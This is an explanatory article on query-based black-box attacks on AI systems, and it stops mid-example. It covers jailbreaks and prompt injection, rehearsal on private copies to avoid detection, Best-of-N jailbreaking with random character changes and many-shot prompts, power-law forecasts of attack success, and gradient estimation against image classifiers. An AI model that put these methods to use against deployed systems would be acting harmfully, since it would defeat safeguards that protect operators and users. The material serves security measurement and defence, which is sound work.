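# Query-based black-box attacks on AI systems and the advantage of unlimited replay

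## What black-box queries and unlimited replay are

A query-based black-box attack is a trial-and-error search for an input that makes an AI system do something its developer or user does not want. For example, an attacker might want the chatbot on a shop's website to print the confidential instructions the shop wrote for it. The attacker asks outright and is refused, then works through three hundred other wordings, each in a new conversation. A human shop assistant would remember the earlier requests and call the manager long before the last one. The chatbot starts every conversation in the same condition and keeps nothing from earlier ones, so the last request reaches the same system as the first. If one wording works, the attacker can use it again later.

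A *query* is one input and the system's reply to it. The attacker here has *black-box access*, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the system's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its behaviour), its gradients or its internal states. The *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker can make or afford. *Replay* means starting the same system again from the same state, so that it has no memory of earlier tries. It is unrelated to the older network security term "replay attack", in which an eavesdropper records a valid message, such as a login, and sends it again.

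### What the attacker learns from a reply

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) defines *white-box access* as complete knowledge of the model: its architecture and parameters, its internal states, and the gradient of any output with respect to the input. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, so a white-box attacker can calculate much of what a black-box attacker has to find by trial and error. The advantage is smaller on text, because text is made of discrete units and a small change of wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues still find gradient methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend searching among wordings directly. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term *grey-box* for attacks between white-box and black-box, in which the attacker knows,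 for instance, the architecture but not the parameters.

With *score-based access* the reply includes numerical confidences. Suppose an image classifier reports "stop sign" with confidence 0.97, and after a slight change to the picture reports "stop sign" with confidence 0.95. The answer is the same, but the attacker now knows that the change helped. Such replies even allow an estimate of the gradient. If f(x) is the confidence for an image x, and h is a small change to one of its pixel values, then

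[f(x + h) − f(x − h)] / 2h

approximates the slope for that value, at a price of two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so this naive method would spend about 300,000 queries on one full gradient. Much of the research on black-box attacks consists of bringing that bill down, and NIST puts recent methods at typically fewer than 1,000 queries for a successful evasion.

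Language models have scores too, because they produce text in small units called tokens, and some services have reported each token's probability along with the text. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) scored every attempt by the probability the model gave to the exact string they wanted. A rise in that probability from one in a billion to one in a million is progress, even though someone reading the replies would see only failures.

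*Label-only access* gives the attacker only the final decision or text. Most attempts then return the same answer and so reveal little. Attackers on image classifiers get around this by starting with a picture the system already gets wrong and moving it in small steps towards the picture they want, keeping only the steps after which the answer is still wrong. A chatbot's reply is label-only in this sense, but it reveals more than a yes or a no, since a partial answer or a hesitant refusal can show that a wording came close. The attacker can also have a second language model grade the replies. NIST describes setups with an attacking model, a target and a judge that need only query access and no human to revise the attempts.

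The operator of a service decides which of these the public gets, and commercial services often provide less than laboratory experiments assume. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) therefore studied attackers who have few queries, see only some of the scores, or see only the label, in *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. Operators have also reduced the information they provide. According to Hayase and colleagues, OpenAI stopped reporting probabilities for tokens in the user's own prompt around September 2023, and restricted the remaining scores further in March 2024. After the first change, the researchers could still reconstruct the numbers they needed, at a higher cost. In May 2024, they judged that an attacker could still infer those numbers after the second change, at a much higher cost.

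### The loop

Most of these attacks share one structure, which Nasr and colleagues describe as an optimisation loop with four steps to a round. For a black-box attacker it runs like this:

1. Propose a batch of candidate inputs.
2. Send each one as a query and score the reply by how near it came to the goal.
3. Select the candidates worth keeping.
4. Update the way of making proposals, and begin again.

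The person at the shop's chatbot does this informally, noticing that polite requests do better than demands and writing more polite ones. A genetic algorithm does it mechanically by keeping a pool of the best wordings so far and producing variants of them. Nasr and colleagues used a language model to suggest the variants. In their reinforcement-learning version, they adjusted the weights of the model that writes the attempts, so that it produced more attempts like those that had scored well. These are all *adaptive attacks*, meaning that the attacker changes the next attempt based on earlier replies or the defence's design. Someone who works through a fixed list of old tricks is also running a black-box attack, but not an adaptive one.

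Replay gives this loop extra turns and also makes the scores comparable. When wording 20 does better than wording 19 against a system in the same state, the difference comes from the wording or from chance. If the listener remembers earlier requests, the attacker cannot tell whether wording 20 failed because of the wording itself or because nineteen suspicious requests came before it.

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same input can fail on one try and succeed on the next. Researchers therefore often report the *attack success rate at N* (ASR@N), the share of attack goals reached at least once within N tries. This share never falls as N grows.

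### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and rehearsal

The chatbot example is close to a *jailbreak*, an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* instead targets the model's user, through instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, that make it act against the user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate puts hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model may do so. David C attributes this weakness to the way language models predict the next token from all the text they are given, with no internal distinction between instructions and data.

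The mathematics of repeated tries looks similar for the two attacks, but in practice they differ in how much feedback the attacker gets. A jailbreaker sees every reply. A candidate who submits a doctored CV usually cannot watch the recruiter's session, so a failed attempt brings only a rejection letter or silence, and the candidate cannot try again for the same vacancy. Taken by itself, such an attempt puts the candidate in a position close to that of a confidence trickster facing a stranger.

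In *rehearsal*, the attacker perfects the input on a private copy or an ordinary account, with as many tries as the budget allows, and uses it on the real target only when it works, so the victim's logs contain one attempt, a successful one. The US non-profit MITRE lists this pattern as *Verify Attack* in its catalogue of attack techniques on AI. According to the entry, the attacker tests through a public interface or on an offline copy, then attacks at a time of their choosing, and can test once and then attack many devices that run copies of the same model.

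Developers also test attacks repeatedly, to find vulnerabilities before attackers do. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against its browser agent, which views pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. The security news site CyberScoop reported that this automated attacker sends a trial injection to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond to the malicious text. According to TechInformed, the attacker then receives a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, which it uses as feedback. An outsider with an ordinary account could run the same kind of loop, but would normally get a less detailed record of what went wrong.

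The value of a rehearsal depends on how closely the copy resembles the target. The candidate may not know which model the recruiter uses, what instructions surround it or what filters stand in front. If the attacker has to practise on a different system, success depends on *transfer*, which means that an input found on one system also works on another. MITRE's *Black-Box Transfer* covers attacks in which the attacker develops inputs on stand-in models with full access and expects them to work on the target if the stand-ins are similar enough. Hayase and colleagues cite earlier work in which strings built on Vicuna, a freely downloadable model, succeeded against GPT-4 in 46% of cases and against Google's Bard in 66%, but against Anthropic's Claude in only 2%.

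An attacker without a good copy of the target system has to practise on the system itself, where the operator can notice the attempts. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an injection, and advises operators to watch for failed tool calls (attempts by the model to use other software) as an early sign of an attack. This is sound advice, but it only helps detect attempts made on the operator's own system.

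### The parts of unlimited replay

"Unlimited replay" bundles together several advantages that an operator can attack separately.

One advantage of unlimited replay is that an attacker can return to the same state. Many language model APIs do not store the conversation on the server, so the customer's program sends the whole exchange with each request. An attacker can therefore restart from any point in a conversation, for example by keeping nine turns that went well and retrying the tenth until it does too. The operator of a hosted service can interfere by changing the model or its filters, which may invalidate what the attacker has learned, but an attacker who needs only an afternoon can finish between updates.

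Even if the model doesn't retain earlier queries, its operator can record them. A *stateful defence* judges each query together with earlier ones, to distinguish three hundred variations on one request from three hundred unrelated customers' requests. It has to recognise which queries belong together, which is harder when they come from many accounts.

Attackers can also take advantage of identical copies of a model. According to MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access*, many applications rely on the same models and so share the same vulnerabilities, and an attacker can look for weaknesses through the general interface before turning to the applications. A hosted service can do little about this, since its business is selling one model to many customers. Those customers can make the copies less alike by varying the instructions and filters they put around the model.

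Attempts are also cheap and can run in parallel. Hayase and colleagues spent $80 in total attacking an OpenAI model with 574 different target strings. A host can cap the number of queries or raise their price. It can also penalize failed attempts by banning accounts that look malicious, verify identities so that banned users cannot return under another name, and keep logs so that attempts are no longer private. NIST lists all of these measures except raising the price, and adds hiding the scores, but warns that restrictions on use may get in the way of legitimate users. Logging is also weaker against rehearsal than against open-ended search because, as MITRE observes, an attacker who only wants to confirm a finished attack may need very few queries.

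None of this applies to an *open-weight model*, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The attacker runs the model on a private machine, so the developer has no account to ban and no log to read. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old file still works and returns to exactly the same state every time. This offline work is hard to detect, as MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* notes, and the attacker also has white-box access. For jailbreaks, the search may not be necessary, since anyone with the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The more serious use of replay on open weights is therefore to attack other people's systems. A company that builds a product on an open-weight model can log and restrict what the model does in its own installation, but not in the attacker's copy. Closed models are only partly protected, because an attacker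 can use a downloaded model as a stand-in, a practice described in MITRE's *Create Proxy AI Model*.

### From spam filters to language models

The idea is older than chatbots. In 2004, researchers analysed how a spammer could best disguise a message from a filter, assuming the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*. Their spammer opens a test account behind the filter, sends messages to it and sees which ones arrive. This gives the spammer label-only access, one yes or no per message, and a way to rehearse before the real mailing.

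Lowd and Meek wanted to disguise spam by adding or altering as few words as possible. Their algorithm starts from a message that gets through and undoes its differences from the intended spam one at a time, keeping each reversal if the message still passes the filter. It then tries to replace pairs of changes with single ones. They proved that for filters that add up a weight for each word, the result never needs more than twice the minimum number of changes, and the number of queries grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. On filters trained with 500,000 Hotmail messages, over half the successful runs came within 17% of the minimum, and the worst was 50% above it. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list.

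A companion paper, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how much the feedback helped. In the attack, the spammer pads messages with words typical of legitimate mail. To find these words, the spammer first finds two messages that differ by a single word, one blocked and one not, so that both are probably close to the filter's dividing line. The spammer then adds a dictionary word to the blocked message. If the message now passes, the word is a good one. The numbers below are for getting half of the currently blocked spam through the two kinds of filter the paper tested.

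| Method | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| Educated guesses, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search | 59 words, 3,083 queries | 20 words, 4,262 queries |
| Thorough search | 29 words, 61,982 queries | 9 words, 68,987 queries |

Whether the thorough search is worthwhile depends on how much the spammer stands to gain. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting ten million messages past a filter, but thought 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected a thousand accounts. They also doubted that random wrong answers would protect a filter, because the spammer could repeat a test and average the results.

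The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filter so that it did not stay fixed. Words found by the quick search had reduced the amount of spam the maximum entropy filter blocked by 99.76%. After retraining on doctored messages, the filter blocked about as much as before the attack. However, they did not test a new search against the retrained filter, and they wrote that the outcome would depend on whether the operator retrained faster than the spammers found new words.

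Neural networks became the main target in the following decade. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find small changes to an input that made a network misclassify it, which required white-box access. Attackers without that access at first developed attacks on their own models and transferred them to the target, and later queried the target directly. By 2018 Ilyas and colleagues had fooled a commercial image service, Google Cloud Vision, through its public interface, and by 2024 Hayase and colleagues had run the same kind of search against a commercial language model.

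## How the chance of success grows with the number of tries

Suppose a single query has a probability p of getting the reply the attacker wants, and replay keeps p the same on every try. The query fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the next, then N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

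1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.1%, the model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000. An attacker with three tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999^3, or 0.3%. With a thousand tries the chance is 63%, and with three thousand it is 95%. A developer who tests the request once will almost certainly see a refusal, even if an attacker with thousands of tries is likely to succeed.

While the number of tries, N, is small compared with 1/p, where p is the chance that a single try succeeds, the chance of at least one success is roughly N times p, so doubling the tries roughly doubles it. The curve then flattens, since the chance cannot exceed 100%. The first success takes 1/p tries on average (here 1,000), but half of all attackers succeed within 693.

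### When some requests are harder than others

Experimenters usually test a set of requests and report ASR@N, the share they break at least once in N tries. Because p differs from request to request, putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong ASR@N.

Suppose that half the requests in a set have p = 0 and the other half have p = 1%. After a hundred tries, none of the first half and 63% of the second half will have broken, or about 32% of the set. Applying the formula to the average p of 0.5% gives 1 − 0.995^100 = 39%. After a thousand tries, the true figure is almost at its ceiling of 50%, while the formula gives 99%.

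Calculating ASR@N from the average p treats all requests as equally difficult, so it always overestimates ASR@N when their difficulty varies. An easy request that succeeds forty times counts only once toward ASR@N, so the other thirty-nine successes raise the average p without raising ASR@N.

The average success rate per try can also rank two defences wrongly. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 tries at each of 100 harmful requests against Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model. A defence that has the model assess each request before answering stopped 99.8% of the tries, while a separate classifier that screens requests stopped 95.6%. Yet the attacker succeeded at least once on 12 requests under the first defence and on 10 under the second, because the about 20 successes under the first were spread over more requests than the about 440 under the second.

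### How a power law arises

To describe a whole range of difficulties, statisticians often use the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, and gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to

p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1).

The average p is α/(α + β). The smaller α is, the more requests have a p close to zero.

The share of requests still unbroken after N tries is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the weight by (1 − p)^N only changes β into β + N, so the average has an exact form:

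unbroken share = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)].

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The first bracket does not depend on N, and for large N the second is close to N^(−α), so the unbroken share falls as a power of N.

When α = 1, the formula simplifies to β/(β + N). If β = 99, the average p is 1%. The table compares this set with one in which every request has p = 1%.

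| Tries | Unbroken if every p is 1% | Unbroken if p varies (α = 1, β = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 1% |

After N tries, the requests that remain unbroken are roughly those with p below 1/N. If p follows a Beta distribution across requests, their number is proportional to (1/N)^α. With α = 1, making ten times as many tries cuts the number of unbroken requests to about a tenth. With α = 0.5, the same reduction takes a hundred times as many tries.

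*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. For large N, the unbroken share falls as N^(−b) if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), and under mild conditions only then. The distribution need not be a Beta, and easy requests don't affect the exponent. Each request's chance of remaining unbroken still falls exponentially, as (1 − p)^N. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because a few very hard requests slow its decline.

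### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

The best-known measurements of this curve come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent each one up to 10,000 times with small random changes, such as shuffled letters inside words, random capitals and the occasional altered character. The procedure stops at the first success and, unlike more complex attacks, doesn't use earlier replies to improve the next attempt, so it is close to the pure case of the formula. GPT-4o graded the replies, and the researchers then checked every flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it contained information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete.

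The models date from 2024, so these rates are historical. The costs cover the whole run, including grading, which made up 95% of the total for the cheapest models.

| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | ASR@10,000 | Cost of the 10,000-try run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% | $1,352 |
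| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% | $3,428 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording, and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none. The researchers had switched off Gemini's optional safety filter, reasoning that an attacker would do the same. Early tries were much better value than later ones. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 tries cost about $14 and got the model to comply with 41% of the requests, while the remaining 9,900 cost over $1,300 and added 37 percentage points.

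The method also worked with pictures and speech. Hughes and colleagues put the requests into pictures with random fonts, colours and positions, and into recordings with random changes of speed, pitch and background noise. After 7,200 tries on GPT-4o, the method had succeeded on 56% of the requests with pictures, compared with 87% with text. With speech, it succeeded on just over 70% on OpenAI's voice interface.

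#### The fitted curve

Hughes and colleagues found that their results lay close to the curve

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b),

with a and b fitted separately for each model. When the ASR is near 100%, −log(ASR) almost equals the unbroken share, so this is nearly the power law derived above. The numbers for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how well it can fit. With natural logarithms, −log(ASR) is 0.89 after 100 tries and 0.47 after 1,000. If it falls by the same factor again, it will be 0.25 after 10,000 tries, which corresponds to an ASR of 78.2%. The measured rate was 78.0%.

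Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 tries and used it to predict the final result. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average and tended to be too low for the models that broke most often. The researchers attributed this partly to their procedure, which treated any request still unbroken after 1,000 tries as unbreakable. When they instead gave those requests small random probabilities of being broken, the error for text on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, but the new forecast for pictures on the same model was 32 points too high. The forecast therefore depends on an assumption about the requests for which the data contain only failures.

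Schaeffer and colleagues later reanalysed these data and found that the failure rate on individual requests did fall exponentially with the number of tries. They also explained an exception in the original results, Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose failures fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against that model within the allowed number of tries, so there were no very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate. They suspect that power laws appear so often partly because benchmark designers choose requests with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are drawn to tidy patterns. If so, the exponent depends on the test set as well as the model.

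Independent evidence suggests that difficulty depends partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by how many tries each had needed, and the rankings were strongly correlated for most pairs of models (typically 0.6 to 0.8). The exact number of tries was much less predictable.

#### What the random changes add

An attacker could also send the identical request repeatedly and rely on the model's own randomness. Hughes and colleagues tried this 500 times per request. It succeeded on about 7% of the requests against Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared with 24% with the random changes. The changes also raised the success rate on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by a factor of 3.5 on one model and 22 on the other.

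They also varied the *temperature*, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At temperature 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so repeating an unchanged request 500 times gained almost nothing. Altered requests still worked at temperature 0, though the success rate for text fell by between 0.7 percentage points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Removing the randomness from a model's output therefore defends against plain repetition but not against an attacker who varies the input.

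A request that worked once often failed when it was sent again. The paper's introduction gives a repeat success rate of about 20%, while its detailed results give averages of 30% for text, 25% for pictures and 15% for speech. For text, the rate ranged from 15% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The low repeat rate is partly a selection effect, because the first success among thousands of tries is often a mediocre wording that worked by chance.

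If an attacker finds a wording on a private account and its repeat rate is 20%, it would have a 20% chance of working in a single try at the real target. The chance of at least one success rises to 49% with three tries and 89% with ten. The attacker can also use more queries in rehearsal to retest each successful wording and keep only the reliable ones. This would be easier at temperature 0, where most successful wordings worked either nearly every time or hardly ever.

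A better starting prompt raises p in the formula, so fewer tries are needed. Hughes and colleagues put a hundred examples of models answering other harmful requests before each request, a published technique called many-shot jailbreaking. The answers were real ones from their own random-change attack. Many-shot jailbreaking alone succeeded on 6% of the requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Combined with random changes, it reached in 218 tries the success rate that random changes alone had reached in 6,000.

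### Forecasts from a hundred tries

Running 10,000 tries per request is expensive, so a developer would like to estimate the result from a small sample. Using each request's observed success rate as its true p fails on the hard requests. If a request has p = 0.3%, a hundred tries will produce no successes with probability 74%. The estimated p is then zero, which implies that the request can never break, even though it would break within a thousand tries with probability 95%.

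Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to all the requests together. For each request they count the successes in n tries, and they choose the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. A request with no successes then counts as probably hard, without counting as impossible. The forecast uses the power law and the measured ASR@n:

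ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

Feng and colleagues tested this on the same 159 HarmBench requests, with three attacks, two target models and two automated judges. For each combination, they made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true curve. From samples of 100 tries, the Beta method predicted ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious method's error was 12.04 points, and it never overestimated. They also estimated how many tries an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. In three cases, they estimated 466 tries where the measured value was 484, 382 where it was 320, and 197 where it was 223.

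The fitted values of α also show why a test with one try per request can mislead. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that uses a specially trained language model had a fitted average success rate of about 27% on the first try, compared with about 15% for the random character changes. After 15 tries the random changes had overtaken it, and after 1,000 they had broken 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for the trained attack. The trained attack had an α of 0.16 and the random changes 0.37, so ten times as many tries left 69% of the unbroken requests still unbroken for the trained attack and 43% for the random changes. The trained attack did well on the easy requests, but its p was near zero for many others.

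In 9 of the 12 combinations, the data passed a statistical test of the Beta assumption. In the other three, too many requests almost always failed or almost always succeeded. The forecasts were still fairly accurate in those three, but Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge. A developer cannot reuse them for a different set.

### The dispute over the shape of the curve

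Two papers from 2026 question whether a power law is the right description. The disagreement is about the hardest requests, and it grows as forecasts extend further beyond the data.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found two regimes. When they sampled replies to plain harmful requests, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power of N. When they added a string of text optimised to weaken the model's refusals, it could fall much faster, as

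N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

(They call the added string a prompt injection, but it is part of the user's own request, so it is a jailbreak in the sense used here.) The exponential factor appears when even the hardest request has a p above some minimum. If that minimum is 1%, μ is about 0.01, and after 1,000 tries the exponential factor alone cuts the unbroken share to less than a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be. If some requests have a p arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. The exponential fall was clear on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, but a stronger GPT model followed the power law even with the string.

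Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that neither the power law nor the exponential is a property of the model. He borrows from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap and occasionally gets enough energy to jump out. Each request has a barrier E, and a try crosses it with probability p = e^(−E). Random changes to the request and a higher temperature can make crossing easier. The barriers roughly follow a bell curve across requests.

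A bell curve of barriers produces fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent keeps rising as N grows, and each tenfold increase in tries removes a larger fraction of the remaining failures. Biroli measured an exponent of 0.1 at two tries and above 2 somewhere between a hundred and a thousand tries, with no sign of levelling off.

The exponent's rise from a low starting value is only weak evidence against a Beta distribution, which produces a similar rise. In the example with α = 1 and β = 99, the exponent after N tries is N/(99 + N), so it rises from 0.02 at two tries to 0.91 at a thousand. The measured exponent did not level off, however, and that does count against the Beta distribution. Forecasting is a better test. Biroli fitted both models to at most 100 altered versions of each request and predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000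 versions. On two small Qwen models, his forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the Beta method's were off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

Biroli attributes the exponential regime to the small size of the test sets. Every finite set has a hardest request, and once the others have broken, the curve shows only that one. The curve for a single request is always exponential. When he drew random subsets from his 400 requests, the exponential fall began later in larger subsets. This may be compatible with what Halder and colleagues measured, because a strong string also raises p for the hardest request, so a finite set reaches its exponential end after fewer tries. The two papers would then disagree only about much larger sets, which neither has tested.

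Biroli's evidence also has limits. The models were open-weight, with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. In most experiments he added noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which needs white-box access, though a check with character changes gave the same structure. Whether data on large commercial models look like a power law can depend on which of two reasonable measures is used. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell by 47% with each tenfold increase in tries, as a power law requires. The unbroken share fell by 37% at the first increase and 41% at the second, a slight acceleration that a power law would not produce.

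The choice of curve seems to matter little when forecasting from 100 tries to 1,000, and either curve is far better than assuming that requests not yet broken are safe. Forecasts for a million tries would differ widely, and there are no data to decide between them.

### Errors by the judge

All these figures depend on a judge, usually another language model, that decides whether a reply was harmful. A judge's mistakes add up over repeated tries in the same way as an attacker's successes. Suppose the model always refuses a request, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of the refusals as successes. The chance that the judge marks at least one of 100 tries as a success is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 63% after 1,000 tries and nearly 100% after 10,000. A judge that is accurate enough for single-try tests may therefore be useless when an attacker gets thousands of tries.

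In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from 2023. With one reply to each request, none of their three judges counted any success. They then generated 100 replies to each request at their software's default temperature. The ASR rose to 100% under a simple judge that counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and to 50% under a stricter one, a language model that scored whether the reply was specific and convincing. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

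The 50% figure may not be accurate either. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the stricter judge against human labels, and picking the highest-scoring of 100 replies also favours those that this judge mistakenly scores too high. But the jump from zero suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of what the model will do when asked a hundred times.

Biroli checked his judges with a blind human audit of 500 replies. Granite Guardian had flagged 4.4% of all replies as harmful, but only 14% of its flags on the audited model were correct. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%, and 79% of its flags were correct. Granite's false alarms thus amounted to nearly 4% of all replies. If they were spread evenly over the requests, 98% of requests would appear broken within 100 tries because of false alarms alone. When Biroli repeated his analysis with the stricter HarmBench classifier, his curve still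 forecast well, but the barriers were higher. His results therefore support the shape of the curve more than any absolute level of safety.

Grading errors can also lower the measured success rate. Hughes and colleagues stopped the search for each request as soon as the automatic grader reported a success. If a human later rejected that reply, the request counted as unbroken, although more tries might have broken it. They think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at high N.

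Replies correctly judged as successful attacks can still differ greatly in harm. Zhang and colleagues graded their successful replies by how useful they would be to someone with bad intentions. In one experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, an attack succeeded on 67 of 100 requests, but only 24 of those yielded specific, usable instructions.

### Tries that are not really different

The formula assumes independent tries. Zhang and colleagues discovered that in one part of their own work they had repeated the same try a hundred times. One of their attacks always turned a given request into the same text, and they ran the model at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. The stored replies were genuine, so nothing looked wrong on inspection, but they differed slightly only because of how the server batched its calculations. The researchers raised the temperature to 1 and reran all the experiments.

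As a simple check, they recommend counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by N. In their repeated experiments, the result was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value means that the attacker is learning little from further tries of that kind. The experiment may still be sound, since a filter that blocks every try returns the same standard refusal each time.

Repeating a wording does not raise the chance of success if the system always answers the same text in the same way. Suppose an attacker sends such a system 100 different wordings, ten times each. These 1,000 tries count as only 100. If each new wording has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance is 9.5%, whereas the formula with N = 1,000 would give 63%.

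When researchers have stored a number of genuinely different tries, they can calculate ASR@N for any smaller N without assuming a particular distribution. If k of M stored tries at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is

1 − C(M−k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With 2 successes in 100 tries, a random ten contain at least one with probability 19%. Zhang and colleagues average this over all requests. The formula describes the stored tries exactly, but it describes a real attacker only if that attacker's tries would vary in the same way.

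Outside the laboratory, the chance of success per try, p, may change during an attack. If the operator bans the account after fifty suspicious queries or updates the model's filters, p falls, and a formula that assumes a constant p overstates the danger. The formula understates the danger when the attacker learns from the replies, because p then rises as the search goes on.

### Requests that may never break

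It is harder to tell whether p is exactly zero for some requests. Hughes and colleagues write that their trends suggest the method may eventually break any request, but that this needs testing at much larger N. Neither the fitted curve nor the Beta method can show whether p is ever exactly zero, because a power law eventually reaches 100% whatever the data, and a Beta distribution puts no requests at exactly p = 0.

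Feng and colleagues offer an extended version in which a share π of the requests is unbreakable, for instance because a filter always catches them. The forecast then becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) · (1 − c · N^(−α)),

where c is the constant Γ(α+β)/Γ(β), and the ceiling is 1 − π. In the earlier example, where half of the requests had p = 0, π would be 50%. To estimate π from an experiment, however, one has to tell impossible requests from very hard ones, and both produce nothing but failures.

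Failures can only set an upper limit on p. If N tries have all failed, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence, because any larger value would have produced at least one success in at least 95% of such experiments. After 10,000 failures, the limit is 0.03%. If p were exactly that, the request would probably succeed at least once in the next 10,000 tries. To lower the limit to one in a million, a developer would need about three million failures, all independent and correctly judged.

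## Experiments on image classifiers and game-playing programs

Attacks on image classifiers use the replies to guide later queries, whereas Best-of-N Jailbreaking changes each request at random without using the refusals. With classifiers, it is also easy to measure how much a reply helps the attacker, because the output is a label or a number that researchers can check without a judge. Most of the results below date from 2017 to 2020 and describe the classifiers of that time, but researchers still use and improve the algorithms.

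The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an almost identical one that it mislabels. Any wrong label counts as success in an *untargeted* attack, while a *targeted* attack must produce one particular wrong label and usually takes more queries. Many of the experiments used ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

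An attacker who has the gradient knows which way to change every pixel value. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) estimated the gradient using the two-query difference described earlier, changing one pixel value at a time with a step of 0.0001. They measured how far the logarithm of the wrong label's confidence was below that of the right label's, rather than using the confidence itself, because a well-trained classifier often gives almost all its confidence to one class and the logarithm makes small changes in the other classes' confidences visible.

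The largest network that Chen, Zhang and colleagues attacked, Google's Inception-v3, takes pictures with 268,203 pixel values. Estimating one full gradient would take 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients. They therefore estimated only 128 slopes per round, using 256 queries, and changed those 128 values before the next round. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 3,072 numbers and enlarged it to cover the picture, moving to finer patterns only when the coarse one stopped helping.

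The untargeted attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet photographs, with at most 384,000 queries per photograph. A targeted attack could take many more queries. The search needed about 3.9 million to get a bagel classified as a "grand piano", a label to which the classifier had given 0.0006% confidence.

Ilyas and colleagues changed all the pixel values at once, in random directions:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σu_i) − P(x − σu_i)] · u_i

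Here ĝ is the estimated gradient, P is the confidence in the label the attacker wants, σ is a small step size, and the sum runs over n random directions u_i. The sum weights each direction by how much P rises along it.

A picture with only two pixel values shows the difference between the methods. Suppose P is now 0.2 and rises by 0.3 per unit of the first value and 0.1 per unit of the second, so the true gradient is (0.3, 0.1).

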